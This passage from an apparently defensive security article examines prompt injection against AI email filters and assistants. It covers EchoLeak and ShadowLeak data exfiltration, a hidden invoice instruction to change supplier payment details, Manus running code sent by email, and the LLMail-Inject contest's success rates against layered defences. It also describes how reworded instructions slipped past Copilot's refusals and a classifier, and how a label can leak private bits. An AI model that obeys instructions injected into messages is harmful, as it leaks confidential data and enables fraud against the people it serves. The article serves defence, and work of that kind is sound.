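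A second check that uses links and sender history but no language model can limit both losses. The system could hold messages without a verdict until the queue exceeds what staff can review, and then deliver those that pass the second check. An attacker might send the flood of harmless messages first to force this change, and then send the phishing emails. If the second check catches 80% of phishing, the 50 phishing emails would cost about $5,000 instead of $25,000.

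### When the same model can act

Many organisations use one model both to judge messages and to summarise them, draft replies or call tools. An injection can then do more than change a label. Mascellino reports an example from Barracuda in which an invoice email contained hidden instructions for an assistant to add a false priority task to its summary. The task was to change a supplier's payment details. The assistant needed no access to the bank, because the employee who read the summary might make the payment.

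An agent with tools can do harm before anyone reads its answer. TechRadar's *This popular AI agent could be hacked by a single email* describes a test of Manus, an AI agent connected to Gmail. Researchers at Salt Labs sent it an email containing disguised code. Manus ran the code and warned the owner only afterwards. The developer has since fixed the flaw. In the AgentPhishing tests, some agents complied with phishing emails that contained no commands to a model.

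The best-known case of this kind is EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can search an employee's mail, files and chats. Aim Security found the flaw in January 2025 and reported it to Microsoft. Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, explains that the attacker worded the email as a request to its human recipient and never mentioned AI. Microsoft's injection classifier let the email through.

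The employee didn't have to open the email. When the employee later asked Copilot a work question, Copilot retrieved the email along with internal material and followed the email's instructions. It put confidential data into the web address of an image in its answer. The employee's software loaded the image automatically, which sent the data to the attacker's server. The attack also got past a filter that removed outside links and a rule that limited where images could come from.

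In *EchoLeak*, Reddy and Gujral (2025) call the attack the first real-world exploit of its type, where "real-world" means that the target was a real product. Researchers demonstrated the attack, and nobody has found evidence that criminals used it. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, and it became public in June as CVE-2025-32711. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), Microsoft rated its severity 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5.

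The paper also describes ShadowLeak, a similar flaw in ChatGPT's research agent when connected to Gmail. The agent sent the stolen data from OpenAI's systems, so the victim's organisation might have had no record of it. OpenAI fixed the flaw in August 2025. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes an earlier Copilot flaw that also began with an email but required the user to click a link.

On 3 December 2026, after Microsoft's earlier repairs, the same research team, now at Cato Networks, disclosed three more ways to steal data from Copilot with an email. Infosecurity Magazine's *Three Zero-Click Vulnerabilities Discovered in Microsoft 365 Copilot* reports that the data could leave through an image, a document that Copilot generated, or the environment in which Copilot runs code. Microsoft patched all three between September and November, and Cato knew of no affected customers. Rewording an instruction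 could also still get it past Copilot, which refused a direct instruction but followed one that looked like a routine business requirement, according to TechRadar's *Hackers build zero-click attacks in Microsoft Copilot* (2026).

Reddy and Gujral recommend keeping outside emails separate from internal documents in the prompt and limiting what an outside email can cause the assistant to retrieve. The limit is more dependable if ordinary code enforces it, but it also prevents the assistant from answering some useful questions, such as whether a supplier's email agrees with an internal contract.

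### A contest against a defended assistant

EchoLeak was the work of one expert team, whereas *LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) measured how well a large group of attackers did against a simulated email assistant. Each contestant wrote an email meant to make the assistant send an unauthorised message. To succeed, the email had to reach the model's prompt, avoid detection, and cause the assistant to call its email tool with the right address and content. In one scenario, the content had to include a confidential profit forecast from another email.

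The contest ran in two phases between December 2024 and April 2025, with 839 participants and 461,640 submissions. The assistant used either Phi-3-medium or GPT-4o-mini, both from 2024. Contestants knew how the defences worked and faced no penalty for failure. They learned which steps each email had completed, but they couldn't see the assistant's answers.

In the first phase, about 3,000 of 370,724 submissions (0.8%) succeeded, but the share of teams that eventually succeeded was far higher. The table shows that share for the profit-forecast scenario with GPT-4o-mini, and the average number of failed attempts before a team's first success across all scenarios.

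| Defence | Teams that succeeded | Failed attempts before first success |
|---|---|---|
| Text classifier | 60.0% | 89 |
| Marking the emails as untrusted text | 52.9% | Not reported |
| Detector based on the model's internal activity | 44.0% | 159 |
| Language-model judge | 31.8% | 506 |
| All four together | 16.6% | Not reported |

A few very persistent teams raise the averages in the last column, so a typical team probably needed fewer attempts.

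Contestants also found it hard to write emails that both avoided detection and controlled the assistant. The assistant called the tool for 19% of the emails that a defence detected, but for only 4% of undetected emails. When the researchers later ran the detectors on all the first-phase emails that had triggered the tool, the language-model judge caught 99.4% and two versions of the text classifier caught 60% and 68%. This is good evidence for having a model that only returns a label check emails before they reach an assistant that can act, although the judge looked for injections, not phishing.

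The organisers strengthened the defences for the second phase. No submission then succeeded against GPT-4o-mini with all the defences in place. Several defences changed at once, so the result doesn't show which change mattered.

Newer models remain vulnerable to the contest's emails when no detector protects them. GPT-5 mini made an unauthorised tool call in 47% of replayed attacks and GPT-5 in 22.8%. These rates aren't comparable with the 0.8% in the contest, where an email also had to avoid detection. The researchers then had GPT-5.4 write 500 new attacks using techniques from the contest, and 90 worked on GPT-5.4-mini and 10 on GPT-5.2. Nobody revised the failed attacks, so an attacker who did would probably succeed more often.

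### What a restricted answer guarantees

If the model has no tools and code limits its output to a few labels, no message can make the filter send mail or copy a document into its answer. Telling the model in the prompt to return only a label isn't enough, since an injection may override that instruction.

The guarantee against leaks has a small exception. With $k$ possible labels, one verdict can carry at most

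$$\log_2 k \text{ bits}$$

of information, which is one bit for a choice between "phishing" and "safe". If the prompt contains private information, such as the recipient's earlier mail, an attacker could try to make the label depend on it and then find out whether the message arrived. Learning an unknown six-digit number this way would take at least 20 messages, and more if the model made mistakes. The operator can close this route by leaving out of the prompt anything that the sender shouldn't know.

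The label can still be wrong, and other software, such as Microsoft's triage agent, may act on it. The operator therefore has to restrict both what the model can write and what happens after it labels a message.

### A filter that also writes explanations

A filter that returns a label and a short explanation for analysts has no tool for sending mail, but it can write any text, including a web address or private information from its prompt. If the analysts' software loads images automatically, that text could leak data, as happened in EchoLeak.

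An explanation can also mislead the analyst. An injected message might make the model write that the sender is a known supplier whose request matches an earlier order. The analyst may trust this more than the same claim in the email because it appears to come from the organisation's own system. If a second model processes the explanation, the attacker's instructions may reach that model too.

The operator can reduce these risks by displaying explanations as plain text, without links or images, and by giving the model no private data beyond the message. A stricter option is to replace free text with a fixed list of reasons, such as "asks for a password" or "changes bank details". With two labels and ten reasons that the model can tick or leave blank, an answer carries at most 11 bits and can't contain a sentence written by the attacker. Analysts get less detail from the filter, but they can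 read the original message.

If analysts need full explanations, the system can get the label first and request the explanation separately. A refusal or a very long answer to the second request then can't remove or delay the verdict. Analysts should still check each factual claim in the explanation against the message headers or the organisation's records before releasing the email.
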